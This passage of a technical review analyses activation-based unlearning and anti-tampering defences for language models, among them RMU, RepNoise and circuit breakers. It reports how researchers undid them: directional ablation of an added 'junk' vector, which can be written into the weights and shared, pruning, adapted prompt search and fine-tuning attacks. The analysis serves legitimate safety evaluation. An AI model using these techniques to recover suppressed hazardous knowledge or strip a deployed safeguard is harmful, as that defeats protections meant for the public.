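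Raising c aligns hazardous activations more closely with u. Li and colleagues used c = 300 for their two larger models, and at the larger values Dang and colleagues tried, most cosines were close to 1. WMDP accuracy fell faster at these values, but so did MMLU accuracy. In their 2025 experiments, Dang and colleagues found that a larger c also made the model more fragile when a harmless question contained a forget-set term. A developer using ordinary RMU has to search for a suitable c at each layer.

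Adaptive RMU, the variant that Dang and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces the fixed length c with a multiple of the original activation's length:

target = β · ‖h₀‖ · u

They tried values of β between 2 and 10 and reported results for β = 5. In the simplified calculation, adding this target gives a cosine with u of 5/√26, or about 0.98, regardless of the original activation's length. The same β can therefore work for every layer, though choosing it still takes trial and error.

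At layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, Adaptive RMU lowered accuracy to 23.7% on biology and 26.5% on cybersecurity, while RMU lowered both to 28.8%. Adaptive RMU also reduced general ability more, with an MMLU score of 55.0% against 56.8% for RMU. Its advantage was larger at deeper layers, where it scored an average of 15.6 points lower than RMU on biology and 9.6 points lower on cybersecurity over layers 11 to 31.

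Results for three other models show how much the rescaling helps. Each cell gives accuracy on WMDP biology, WMDP cybersecurity and MMLU, in that order.

| | Yi-6B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.8 / 41.1 / 60.0 | 71.2 / 43.9 / 62.0 | 67.3 / 44.1 / 58.7 |
| Adaptive RMU, layer 7 | 26.1 / 25.5 / 56.5 | 29.3 / 26.8 / 60.0 | 26.3 / 26.3 / 55.7 |
| Adaptive RMU, layer 17 | 30.3 / 25.3 / 45.4 | 35.5 / 28.0 / 61.3 | 27.4 / 27.5 / 56.7 |
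| Adaptive RMU, layer 28 | 42.5 / 30.4 / 59.4 | 69.9 / 43.5 / 61.9 | 66.3 / 43.8 / 58.7 |

Unlearning at layer 7 works in all three models, and at layer 17 it works with some damage to Yi-6B's general ability. At layer 28, Llama and Mistral lose almost none of their hazardous knowledge. There are odd failures at other layers too. On Yi-6B, for instance, layer 8 left biology accuracy at 63.3%, although layers 7 and 9 brought it down to about 26%. The length of the activations therefore explains only part of the results. One plausible reason for the failures near the end is that the model has already computed its answer by then. Łucki and colleagues could read correct answers from the original Zephyr-7B's activations as early as layer 19.

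Rescaling also doesn't improve the detection step. Dang and colleagues repeated Adaptive RMU on Zephyr-7B with the biology and computing retain sets in place of Wikitext. In 26 of the 29 layers they tried, biology accuracy stayed at 62% or higher. In the other three it fell, but so did MMLU accuracy, to between 29% and 38%. They found that the forget and retain sets share much of their vocabulary. With these retain sets, training either left both kinds of text alone or scrambled far too much, as one would expect if the edited layers depend heavily on vocabulary.

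### What reaches the later layers

The 2024 paper also explains why the layers after the edited ones fail. Dang and colleagues start from the idealised assumption that a hazardous activation is the target vector plus a small error:

h = c·u + ε

where ε follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance η in each entry. The later layers apply some complicated function g to this activation, and a final matrix W turns the result into the scores for the next token, called logits. Because ε is small, a straight-line approximation around c·u gives

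logits ≈ W·g(c·u) + W·G·ε

where G contains the derivatives of g at c·u. The logits then follow a normal distribution with mean W·g(c·u) and covariance η·W·G·Gᵀ·Wᵀ.

The first term is the same for every hazardous prompt, because c and u are fixed. Only ε varies between prompts, and in this picture it is noise, so the output barely depends on the question. If ε were zero, the model would favour the same letter on every hazardous multiple-choice question and score about 25%.

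Real activations probably don't fit this assumption, because the error may not be noise. In the simplified calculation with L = 2, the activation after RMU is h₀ + c·u, so ε is the whole original activation. It is small compared with c·u but contains all the information the model had computed about the token. Models like Zephyr rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each block processes it, which would shrink the original content to 29% of its former strength. A later layer would therefore receive a weakened version of the usual signal added to a strong constant one.

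The edited layers may overwrite the original activation or only drown it out with an added vector. Test scores would be similar in both cases, but the second would be easier to reverse. Removing the direction that the edited layers add should bring back much of the knowledge if the activation was only drowned out, but would leave nothing useful if it was overwritten.

Dang and colleagues also expected unlearned models to be less confident about the tokens they generate, because in earlier research neural networks tended to give lower scores on inputs unlike their training data. Lower confidence does not follow from the equations, since a constant activation could also produce one wrong token with high confidence.

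Researchers tested this by giving the original Zephyr-7B and RMU versions of it 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. They had each model generate 30 tokens per question and recorded the maximum logit, the highest score the model gave to any token, at every step. The RMU models' maximum logits peaked at lower values than the original model's and clustered more tightly, in a roughly normal distribution. The clustering fits the idea that the output hardly depends on the prompt. The lower values are weaker evidence of low confidence, because a token's probability depends on how its logit compares with the others, and lowering every logit by the same amount would change no probabilities.

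In 2025, Dang and colleagues gave another argument for why scrambled activations produce wrong answers. Let ℓ(z) be the model's loss on the correct output when the activation is z, and add a small random vector v with mean zero and variance μ in each entry. Then, on average,

ℓ(z + v) ≈ ℓ(z) + (μ/2) · Tr(H)

where Tr(H) adds up how sharply the loss curves in each direction around z. If the loss curves upward overall, as it would near a minimum, random disturbances raise it. Scrambling activations would then have much the same effect as training the model directly to get hazardous text wrong. They found that RMU and its variants did generally raise the loss on WMDP questions. But the formula requires a small disturbance that averages to zero, while RMU adds a long vector that always points the same way, so the argument fits RMU only loosely.

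The logit lens gives a more direct look at the later layers by converting an intermediate layer's activations into token scores as if that layer were the last. Łucki and colleagues used it to see which of the four letters each layer favoured on the biology questions. The RMU model stayed close to chance at every layer, reaching at most 31.8%. A safety-trained model, which had learned to refuse such questions, reached 48.2% at its best layer even though its final answers scored 27.9%. RMU thus seems to prevent the model from working out an answer at all, whereas the refusing model works out many of the answers and then suppresses them in its last layers. The logit lens reveals only what the model computes on a given prompt, so it cannot show whether the facts are still in the weights.

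### Why prompt search failed at first

Some jailbreaks come from an automatic search. A program adds a string of tokens to a prompt and keeps replacing them until the model gives the desired answer. Trying every replacement would take too long, so the program uses gradients to estimate how much closer each one would bring the model to that answer. Li and colleagues tried such a search against RMU without success and took this as a sign of robustness.

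Dang and colleagues explain the failure with the same assumption of a near-constant activation. A token in the prompt can influence the answer only through the activations that the later layers receive. By the chain rule,

gradient of the loss for a token = (effect of the token on h) × (effect of h on the loss)

If h stays near c·u whatever the token is, the first factor is close to zero, and so is the product. The program then gets almost no information about which replacements would help, so its choices are little better than random.

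In this account, the search fails because it lacks guidance, so its failure doesn't show that no successful string exists. Łucki and colleagues warn that methods based on adding noise can therefore look stronger in such tests than they are. The protection would also matter little for a model served over an API, because customers who can't see the weights can't compute these gradients anyway.

Łucki and colleagues later used a search adapted to RMU to raise biology accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9% without changing the weights, so the earlier failure did not show that RMU had removed the knowledge. But the result varies between models. When Dang and colleagues ran the adapted search on an RMU model they had trained, biology accuracy rose only from 28.0% to 30.9%.

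## A fixed vector compared with noise drawn from a distribution

RMU moves every hazardous activation toward one fixed point. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) proposes RepNoise, which instead trains a model so that its activations on harmful text look like random samples. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes both methods as pushing activations toward random noise vectors, but RMU's forget loss is lowest when all the activations coincide, while RepNoise's noise term is lowest when they are spread out as random samples would be.

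The methods also have different purposes. Li and colleagues wanted to remove knowledge from models served over an API. Rosati and colleagues wanted to let developers release a model's weights without anyone training it to comply with harmful requests. They started from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which normally refuses such requests, and took 10,000 questions from BeaverTails, a dataset that covers 14 kinds of harm, such as animal abuse and violent crime. They paired each question with a harmful answer and a refusal. A classifier then scored the model's answers to new questions from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). This score mostly reflects whether a model complies, while WMDP tests whether it knows the answer, so the two methods' original results are not directly comparable.

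### The three terms of the RepNoise loss

RepNoise minimises

total loss = L_harmless + β · L_noise − α · log(L_harmful)

| Term | Text | What training does | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_harmless | Refusals | Lowers the usual loss for predicting the next token | The model's final output |
| L_harmful | Harmful answers | Raises the loss for predicting the next token | Every layer, read out as if it were the last |
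| L_noise | Harmful answers | Makes activations resemble Gaussian noise | The MLP output of every layer, before it joins the residual stream |

The minus sign makes training raise L_harmful, so harmful answers become less likely. This loss can grow until it swamps the other terms, which is why Rosati and colleagues took its logarithm. Both terms for harmful answers skip the question itself, because the model still has to understand a question in order to refuse it. The main model used α = 1 and β = 0.001. (These letters follow the paper's algorithm. Its main formula swaps them.)

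For the noise term, Rosati and colleagues draw new vectors at every step from a standard Gaussian distribution, in which each entry has mean 0 and variance 1. They compare these vectors with the activations using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far two sets of samples are from sharing a distribution:

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(n, n′) − 2 · average k(a, n)

Here a and a′ are activations, n and n′ are noise vectors, and k is a similarity measure, close to 1 for neighbouring vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. The last average pulls the activations toward the noise. The first average rises when the activations bunch together, so minimising it pushes them apart, which no term in RMU's loss does.

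To see which terms in the loss mattered, Rosati and colleagues removed some of them and fine-tuned each version on 10,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. The full method then scored 0.12 for harmfulness, compared with 0.73 for the undefended model. Without the noise term the score was 0.71, and without the harmful-answer term it was 0.74. In a milder test with 1,000 pairs, the version without the harmful-answer term scored 0.77, compared with 0.47 for the undefended model. Making activations noisy therefore gave no protection by itself, and it seems to have made the model easier to corrupt.

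RepNoise needs to change much of the network. It can update every layer, while RMU updates three. Rosati and colleagues froze some layers during the defence, then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 harmful pairs at a higher learning rate than in the milder test. The score was 0.10 with or without layers 20 to 31 frozen. Freezing layers 10 to 20 raised it to 0.56, and freezing the first ten raised it to 0.72, about the same as with no defence. The early layers were therefore essential to the defence, and they are also where RMU works best on Zephyr-7B.

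RepNoise hardly affected general ability, lowering the MMLU score from 46% to 45%. But the model fully answered only 71% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, down from 88%. RMU has a similar problem with harmless questions that mention a virus.

### The average and the spread

A short derivation shows what RMU's loss asks for. Let z be the activation of one hazardous token and z̄ the average over many such tokens. Then

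z − c·u = (z − z̄) + (z̄ − c·u)

Squaring the length of both sides produces a cross term, 2(z − z̄)·(z̄ − c·u). It disappears when we average over tokens, because deviations from an average sum to zero. What remains is

mean of ‖z − c·u‖² = ‖z̄ − c·u‖² + mean of ‖z − z̄‖²

Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, use this split to analyse RMU. The first part is the squared distance between the average activation and the target, and the second is the spread of the activations around their average. RMU's loss reaches zero only if the average equals the target and the spread is zero.

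In a hypothetical example, four hazardous texts have two-dimensional activations (2, 0), (0, 2), (4, 2) and (2, 4), and the target c·u is (3, 4). The first two texts continue with the word A and the other two with the word B. A later layer can predict the next word by adding the two coordinates, which sum to 2 before A and 6 before B.

The squared distances to the target are 17, 13, 5 and 1, so the forget loss is 9. The average activation is (2, 2), whose squared distance from the target is 1 + 4 = 5. Each point has a squared distance of 4 from that average, so the spread is 4, and the formula gives 5 + 4 = 9. Shifting all four points by (1, 2) would put their average exactly on the target but leave a loss of 4. Training can remove that remaining loss only by bringing all the points together at (3, 4), which makes them indistinguishable to later layers.

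Matching a Gaussian gives a different arrangement. In two dimensions, a standard Gaussian has average (0, 0) and spread 2, one unit for each coordinate. If we subtract (2, 2) from each of the original points and divide by √2, we get (0, −1.4), (−1.4, 0), (1.4, 0) and (0, 1.4). These points match the Gaussian's average and its variance in each coordinate, though four points are too few to match the full bell shape. RMU's loss for them would be 25 + 2 = 27, three times the starting loss.

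But the four points are still arranged the same way. Their coordinates now sum to −1.4 when the next word is A and 1.4 when it is B, so a later layer can still predict it. That layer could also recover the original activations exactly by multiplying by √2 and adding (2, 2).

This exposes a gap in the theory behind RepNoise. Rosati and colleagues reason that an output cannot contain more information about the input than the activations it comes from. If the activation for a given text were distributed like pure noise, it would contain no information about the text. But a trained model computes the same activation every time it reads the same text. Training can only compare noise with the pooled activations from many texts, and the pool can look Gaussian even if each text still has its own identifiable activation. This may be why the noise term had no benefit without the term that trains directly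 against the harmful answers.

Measurements on the trained models also give only weak support to the idea that RepNoise removes information. Rosati and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish harmful from harmless text by its activations. For the main model, average probe accuracy was only 0.003 lower than for the original model, a difference that could easily be chance. Probe accuracy fell clearly in an earlier version with β = 4, but that version resisted fine-tuning much less well, reaching a harmfulness score of 0.65 after 10,000 pairs. The probes test only whether a model recognises harmful text, though, which it could do without being able to write any.

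A plot of last-layer activations for 100 harmful and 100 harmless samples also fits the theory poorly. The harmful activations were much more tightly clustered than in the original model. Rosati and colleagues took this as a sign of lost structure. They may be right, but the clustering looks more like RMU's collapse than like the spread of preserved noise. The plot doesn't directly test the noise term, which acts on MLP outputs.

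### Targets that keep the original activation

Several other methods scramble activations without sending them all to one point or matching them to a distribution. The table shows how each target would change the four example points if training fitted it perfectly.

| Target | Resulting points | Average | Spread | Next word still predictable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | (2, 0), (0, 2), (4, 2), (2, 4) | (2, 2) | 4 | Yes |
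| RMU | (3, 4) four times | (3, 4) | 0 | No |
| Adaptive RMU, β = 2 | (2.4, 3.2) twice, (5.4, 7.2) twice | (3.9, 5.2) | 6.1 | Yes |
| Random Steering Vector | (5, 4), (3, 6), (7, 6), (5, 8) | (5, 6) | 4 | Yes |
| Circuit breakers, one solution | (0, 2), (−2, 0), (−2, 4), (−4, 2) | (−2, 2) | 4 | Yes |
| Gaussian noise | (0, −1.4), (−1.4, 0), (1.4, 0), (0, 1.4) | (0, 0) | 2 | Yes |

Random Steering Vector (RSV) is a variant of RMU from the 2025 paper by Dang and colleagues. Its target for a hazardous token is h₀ + c·ε, where h₀ is the original activation and ε is a random unit vector. They draw ε from a Gaussian, so unlike RMU's u it can point in any direction. RSV shifts all activations by the same amount, which changes their average but not their spread. Subtracting c·ε would restore every activation exactly.

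Adaptive RMU, which scales the target to the length of the original activation, puts all the points on one line, so only their original lengths distinguish them. In the example, the lengths happen to separate A from B, so the next word remains predictable even though texts with the same next word have merged. The spread has grown from 4 to 6.1 even though information has been lost, so spread is a poor measure of how much information a set of activations contains.

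Random Mapping is the first stage of TAR, a defence that Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). As Qi and colleagues explain, it maximises the cosine similarity between activations and random vectors, so it constrains the activations' direction but not their length.

Circuit breakers have no fixed target at all. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models to break off when they start to produce harmful output. Their loss for a harmful token is

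max(0, cosine of h and h₀)

The loss falls to zero when the new activation is at a right angle to the original, and stays at zero for larger angles. It was applied at layers 10 and 20 through LoRA adapters, and training gradually shifted weight from it to a retain loss like RMU's.

This loss only rules out certain directions for an activation, so it permits very different outcomes. Turning each example point by 90 degrees, as in the table, satisfies it completely and loses no information, since the points can be turned back. Sending all four to (−1, −1) also satisfies it, because that point makes an angle of more than 90 degrees with each of the originals, but it makes the texts indistinguishable. In practice the method worked well against jailbreaks. Averaged over ten tests, nine of them attacks, the rate at which Llama-3-8B complied with harmful requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. Zou and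 colleagues also noticed that activations often became much longer, although the loss did not require it.

Zou and colleagues also tried random targets. Training toward one constant random unit vector failed to converge. A new random vector at every step worked if all its entries were positive, but failed if they were centred on zero. A target that changes at every step pulls activations toward its average, which is well away from zero for positive vectors but at zero for centred ones. RepNoise could not replace its MMD with the squared distance to new Gaussian samples because these also average to zero, so the activations would collapse to zero instead of spreading out. This averaging effect does not explain why the constant vector failed for Zou and colleagues when RMU uses one successfully, though they do say that RMU's loss needs extensive tuning of the vector's length.

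Replacing RSV's random vector with a concept direction still lowers WMDP scores but changes the model's other behaviour. In 2026, Dang and colleagues measured such changes in sentiment and truthfulness. Zephyr-7B originally classified 82.5% of negative sentences correctly in a sentiment test. After unlearning with a direction from negative to positive sentiment, it classified 43.9% correctly and labelled 44.9% as positive. With a random direction, it classified 77.1% correctly. A truthfulness direction raised the model's score on a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions from 39.0% to 44.9%; with a random direction, it scored 38.4%.

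All these additions shift the average activation and keep the spread, as RSV does, but their effects on the later layers differ. A random shift mostly disrupts those layers, while a meaningful one also supplies them with information, even on text unrelated to weapons.

Dang and colleagues also trained models to remove the component of hazardous activations along a direction instead of adding to that component. Removing the truthfulness component from Zephyr-7B lowered its WMDP score from 54.4% to 32.9% and its MMLU score by six points. Removing the component along a random direction lowered the WMDP score only to 50.2% in one experiment, but to 37.7% in another. An activation with 4,096 entries usually has little of its length along any one random direction, so removing that component should have much less effect than adding a long vector.

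### Independence without collapse

RMU's collapse would make it impossible to predict the next word from the activation. Shkabrii and colleagues showed how RMU's loss relates to this goal and why reaching the goal does not require a collapse. They measure dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). For a batch of m tokens it is

HSIC = (1/m²) · tr(K·H·L·H)

The matrix K records how similar each pair of activations is, and L records whether each pair has the same next token. H subtracts the averages, and tr sums the diagonal entries. HSIC is high if tokens with similar activations tend to have the same next token. With suitable similarity measures and unlimited data, it is zero exactly when the activation contains no information about the next token.

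Shkabrii and colleagues proved that

HSIC ≤ q² · p · (mean of ‖z − c·u‖²)

where p is the share of the most common next token in the batch and q limits how fast the similarity measure can change as activations move. The mean on the right is RMU's forget loss. If RMU drives it to zero, HSIC must go to zero as well. That makes sense, because activations that all lie close to one point barely differ, and small differences can reveal only so much.

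The bound is informative only when the forget loss is small. In the four-point example, p is 1/2, and a common similarity measure gives q = 1. The initial loss of 9 then gives a bound of 4.5, which adds no information because HSIC can't exceed 1 with this measure. If training lowers the loss to 0.2, the bound falls to 0.1, well below that maximum. On Zephyr-7B with c = 6.5, the forget loss never came close to zero from layer 11 on, so the bound gives little assurance there.

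A small HSIC does not imply a small RMU loss, because collapse is only the most extreme way to make activations and next tokens independent. Suppose the first and third texts move to (2, 0) and the second and fourth to (0, 2). Each position now has one text that continues with A and one that continues with B, so the activation does not help predict the next token. The spread is still 2, and RMU's loss is 13 + 2 = 15, higher than before any training.

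The difference affects which answers a model can produce after unlearning. Shkabrii and colleagues give the example of a fictional person whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. If RMU collapsed the activations completely, the later layers would receive the same input for both parents, and the model would have to give the same answer for both or no answer at all. Independence allows different wrong answers, such as an actor and a professor of literature. Their method, PINT, minimises HSIC directly at the last layer. It had the best average trade-off between forgetting and general ability in tests covering personal information, hazardous knowledge and copyrighted text.

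The theorem covers the information in activations on the forget set but doesn't address the information stored in the weights. Even a complete collapse at layer 7 would leave the weights of the later layers unchanged.

### RepNoise after retraining

The 2026 survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* lists RepNoise among defences that eliminate harmful representations. Rosati and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful pairs raised the harmfulness score of a model defended with RepNoise from 0.05 to at most 0.13, while the undefended model reached 0.74.

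Further tests by Rosati and colleagues narrow this claim. Training on the same 10,000 pairs at a higher learning rate brought the defended model's score to 0.74. Training for 25 passes on only 100 examples from HEx-PHI, another set of harmful questions, produced the same score, while the same procedure with 100 BeaverTails examples produced just 0.06. A hundred examples are probably too few to teach a model to answer many kinds of harmful questions, so the ability had most likely survived, and the defence probably worked only against text similar to what it had been trained on. When they extended the defence with 230 other HEx-PHI examples, the score after the attack dropped to 0.01. A developer would need to anticipate the kind of text an attacker will use.

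The defence also depends on chance. Rosati and colleagues found that repeating it with a different random seed could produce a model that reached 0.75 after 10,000 pairs. Qi and colleagues tested the effect of chance on the attacker's side by repeating the original test on the released RepNoise model with the same code, data and settings, but shuffling the order of the fine-tuning examples. The original code had kept the order fixed, so it always gave the same result. Over five runs with different seeds, they found that reshuffling alone could make the defence fail.

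An average over seeds would understate this problem, because an attacker with the weights can try several times and keep the best result. Qi and colleagues suggest that developers limit their claims as makers of safes do. For example, one standard rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

Tamirisa and colleagues ran five fine-tuning attacks on models with several different defences, then measured how often jailbreak prompts succeeded. The average success rate was 74.5% for RepNoise, 84.8% for circuit breakers, and 72.5% for a model with only ordinary refusal training. Small differences mean little because RepNoise used an older base model, Llama-2-7B, while the other two used Llama-3-8B. But RepNoise showed no visible advantage over ordinary refusal training.

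These tests mostly measure whether a model complies, while Deeb and Roger came closer to measuring what it still knows. They took a model provided by Rosati and colleagues and divided the data used for the defence into parts that shared little information. They then retrained the model on some parts and tested it on another. Its accuracy recovered to the level that the original model reached after the same kind of retraining. Since the retraining data gave little help with the test questions, most of what the model needed to answer them must still have been in its weights. However, they searched more widely over learning rates and numbers of training passes than they had for other methods, so RepNoise may have made a successful attack harder to find.

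## Removing the added direction from an unlearned model

Removing the added vector from an RMU model's activations can show whether RMU has only masked the knowledge. The paper that introduced RMU did not include this experiment. Its evidence that the knowledge was gone came from trying to read answers from the scrambled activations.

### The evidence from linear probes

Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations at every layer of RMU models. Each probe computed four weighted sums of an activation's entries, one per answer letter. They trained the probes on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half. The probes scored only slightly above chance in both subjects and at every model size tested.

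They concluded that RMU "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially" but changes the model enough to prevent recall. But elsewhere in the paper they wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because they had edited only three layers.

Probes are a good test of whether a model has worked out the right answer but not given it, because the answer would show up in its activations. But like the logit lens, a probe can't find a fact stored in the weights if the model didn't retrieve it for that prompt.

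### How directional ablation works

Directional ablation removes one direction from an activation. Let h be the activation and r a vector of length 1. The dot product h·r measures how far h extends along r, and the ablated activation is

h′ = h − (h·r) r

Nothing of h′ lies along r, and everything at a right angle to r stays as it was.

In this example, r = (0.6, 0.8), and the edited layers add 6.5 times this vector, (3.9, 5.2), to every hazardous activation. The table shows the effect on two hazardous texts, and then what would have happened if RMU had replaced their activations with the target vector instead.

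| | Text 1 | Text 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (1, −1) | (−1, 2) |
| RMU adds (3.9, 5.2) | (4.9, 4.2) | (2.9, 7.2) |
| Ablation after adding | (1.12, −0.84) | (−1.6, 1.2) |
| RMU overwrites | (3.9, 5.2) | (3.9, 5.2) |
| Ablation after overwriting | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The original activations point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.95. Adding the vector raises the cosine to 0.89, so they now point in similar directions. For text 1, h·r is 0.6 × 4.9 + 0.8 × 4.2 = 6.3, and subtracting 6.3 · (0.6, 0.8) leaves (1.12, −0.84), which is close to the original activation. The small difference is the part of the original activation that already lay along r, which ablation also removes. Losing one dimension of two is serious for some texts, but an activation in Zephyr-7B loses only one of 4,096. If RMU had overwritten the activations, ablation would reduce both to zero and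 make the texts indistinguishable.

Ablation only removes a direction from the model's activations, and it removes the same one for every question, so it can't supply the answer to any particular question. If accuracy rises, the answers must have come from the model's own weights.

The experimenter still has to find r, usually by running the original model and the RMU model on the same hazardous prompts and subtracting the original model's average activation from the RMU model's. If RMU adds c·u to every hazardous activation, this difference is exactly c·u. In practice it is an estimate of c·u, and researchers call it the junk direction.

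Someone with the weights does not have to intervene each time the model runs. Removing r from every matrix W that writes to the residual stream has the same effect:

W′ = W − r rᵀ W

The edited model can then never write along r, and anyone can copy and share it like any other model.

### The first ablation of an RMU model

Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai tried this in July 2024, in a few days of exploratory work on Zephyr-7B and the RMU version that Li and colleagues had released. They first compared the two models' activations at the last token of a handful of hazardous prompts. At the start of layer 8, the activations diverged sharply, and those of the RMU model suddenly became much longer. A disturbance would be expected there, because the input to layer 8 is the output of layer 7, where RMU computes its loss.

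They estimated one junk direction for biology and one for cybersecurity, and removed both from the RMU model's activations as it ran. The activations returned to roughly their original lengths and became much more similar to the original model's. The model also wrote coherent text again, though not always the same text as the original model. When asked about a mutation that makes a virus resistant to a drug, the original model named one, while the RMU model produced mostly blank lines. With the directions removed, the RMU model replied in a well-formed sentence that no such mutation was known.

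Arditi and Chughtai also ran WMDP, because a model can write coherent text without having recovered the knowledge. Ablation restored about 71% of the accuracy lost on biology and about 45% of that lost on cybersecurity. They therefore divided RMU's effect into a shallow part, the junk in the residual stream that anyone who knows its direction can remove, and a deeper part, the accuracy that stays lost after the junk is removed.

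They had a guess about the deeper part, which depends on how an MLP block works. The block contains thousands of neurons, and its output is

output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

where aⱼ is how strongly neuron j responds to the input and wⱼ is the vector it writes to the residual stream. The released RMU code trains only the vectors wⱼ. The weights that decide when a neuron responds stay fixed, so the neurons that responded to hazardous text before unlearning still do so afterwards. Arditi and Chughtai suspected that training bends the output vectors of these neurons toward the junk direction. If the neurons used to contribute something useful on hazardous questions, bending them would destroy that contribution. Preliminary experiments to check this were inconclusive.

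If training bends wⱼ into wⱼ + k·r, ablating r recovers almost all of wⱼ, because the old vector is still part of the sum. Its contribution is lost only if training also changes wⱼ in other directions. The guess needs that added assumption to explain a deeper part of the unlearning, and the size of that part has to be measured.

### One direction for each layer

Łucki and colleagues estimated a direction for each of the model's layers and removed it at that layer. Their prompts were questions that a language model had written from the forget texts, so the WMDP questions were not used to choose the directions. They ran this and several other interventions on the same released Zephyr-7B model. The table gives their results as percentages of correct answers, with recovery fractions calculated from them. The MMLU scores are from the biology experiments.

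| | WMDP biology | Recovery fraction | WMDP cybersecurity | Recovery fraction | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4 | – | 42.6 | – | 58.1 |
| RMU model | 29.9 | 0 | 27.7 | 0 | 57.1 |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8 | 0.06 | 30.0 | 0.15 | – |
| Pruning 0.9% of weights | 54.0 | 0.70 | 41.8 | 0.95 | 56.5 |
| One direction, all layers | 54.2 | 0.70 | – | – | – |
| Layer 7's direction, layer 7 only | 56.7 | 0.78 | – | – | – |
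| One direction per layer | 64.7 | 1.01 | 41.6 | 0.93 | 57.3 |

With one direction removed per layer, the RMU model answered as many biology questions correctly as the original did, and its MMLU score did not drop. Removing only a single direction gave 54.2% accuracy on the biology questions, a recovery fraction of 0.70, which is close to Arditi and Chughtai's 71%.

Removing most of the 32 directions was unnecessary. Łucki and colleagues recovered all of the biology score by removing directions only at layers 5, 6 and 7, the layers that RMU had edited. This is strong evidence that the later layers still worked. RMU had not changed their weights, and they produced the usual answers once their input was close to normal.

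An attacker without the original model cannot subtract one model's activations from the other's, but can still estimate the direction from the RMU model alone. Łucki and colleagues compared the RMU model's activations on hazardous prompts with its activations on harmless text and used the difference as the direction. Accuracy on biology rose to 52.5% with Wikipedia as the harmless text and to 54.6% with MMLU questions, which are recovery fractions of 0.66 and 0.72. MMLU accuracy fell by three to five points, probably because the difference between two kinds of text also contains ordinary information about their subjects. Keeping the original model secret therefore protects only 28% to 34% of what RMU suppressed, depending on the harmless text.

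The method doesn't need the original model because successful RMU training makes the added direction easy to find. The training aims to change activations by a large, uniform amount on hazardous text and not at all on other text. When Łucki and colleagues plotted the RMU model's activations along their two main directions of variation, a straight line could almost completely separate the hazardous ones from the harmless ones.

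Other ways of suppressing knowledge were harder to undo by ablation. Łucki and colleagues trained two more versions of Zephyr-7B, one with NPO, which trains a model to make the unwanted answers less likely, and one with DPO, which here trained it to refuse hazardous questions. Removing one direction per layer raised the NPO model's biology score from 29.5% to 45.1%, a recovery fraction of 0.45, and the DPO model's from 27.9% to 50.7%, or 0.62. Even refusal training, which isn't claimed to remove knowledge, withstood this intervention better than RMU. This doesn't show that the DPO model had lost more knowledge, because DPO adjusted the whole network's output without a single target vector, so removing one direction per layer suits it less well. NPO may have produced somewhat deeper unlearning, as Łucki and colleagues suggest, but it also damaged the model more, lowering MMLU to 52.1%.

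RMU variants that keep the original activation in their target ought to be at least as easy to reverse as RMU itself, since subtracting the added vector restores that activation. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their 2026 variant, which has such a target, does not withstand attempts to recover the knowledge. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) extends direction removal beyond hazardous knowledge, using it as one of three robustness tests for a method that unlearns toxic language.

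### Pruning

Łucki and colleagues scored every weight in the RMU model by how much it mattered on the hazardous forget texts and on MMLU questions, then pruned (set to zero) those that mattered only on the hazardous texts. This raised the biology score from 29.9% to 54.0% and the cybersecurity score from 27.7% to 41.8%, whereas the same procedure would be expected to delete hazardous knowledge from a normal model.

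The reversal makes sense if the weights most specific to hazardous text in an RMU model are the ones that produce the disturbance. These made up only 0.9% of all weights, compared with 2.0% for the NPO model and 2.4% for the DPO model. Like ablation, setting weights to zero can't teach a model biology, so this result supports the same conclusion by a quite different method.

Pruning recovered less of the biology score than per-layer ablation did, possibly because a weight can contribute to both the disturbance and the model's normal computation. Pruning keeps or removes the whole weight, while ablation can remove just the part of its output that lies along the added direction.

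### Why reading fails where ablation succeeds

The logit lens found almost nothing at any layer of the unlearned model, whereas it reached 66.2% on biology at the best layer of the original. Linear probes had given similar results. Yet ablating the added direction from the same unlearned model recovered all of the knowledge.

The explanation lies in when a model works out its answer. Consider layer 7 first. If RMU adds the same vector to all hazardous activations, it hides nothing from a linear probe there. Let w be the probe's weights and b its constant term. The probe's score for a letter is then

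w·(h + c·u) + b = w·h + (b + c·w·u)

The added vector shifts the probe's score by the same amount for every question, so retraining the probe with a different constant term cancels the shift. A probe at layer 7 of the RMU model could therefore recover roughly the same information as one at layer 7 of the original model. That information includes little about the answer, because the answer forms only around layer 19 in the original model.

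In the original model, the middle layers retrieve and combine the facts needed to answer the question. In the RMU model, the junk vector dominates the input to these layers, so they compute something else, and there is no answer to read by layer 19. Reading from the early layers also fails, because the model has not yet computed an answer there. Ablating the junk vector's direction at layers 5 to 7 gives the later layers nearly normal input, so they can do their normal computation.

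This account assumes that the edited layers mostly add a vector and do not replace the activation. The recovery by ablation is itself good evidence for that, and Łucki and colleagues' comparison of tokens within one hazardous prompt points the same way. At layer 7 of the RMU model, nearly all tokens after the first suspicious word fragment had cosines above 0.8 with one another. The original model showed no such pattern. A cosine of 0.8 sounds like near-collapse, but it leaves more room than one might think. Suppose each activation is c·u plus a remainder of length L, with the remainders at right angles to u and to each other. The cosine between two tokens is then

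c² / (c² + L²)

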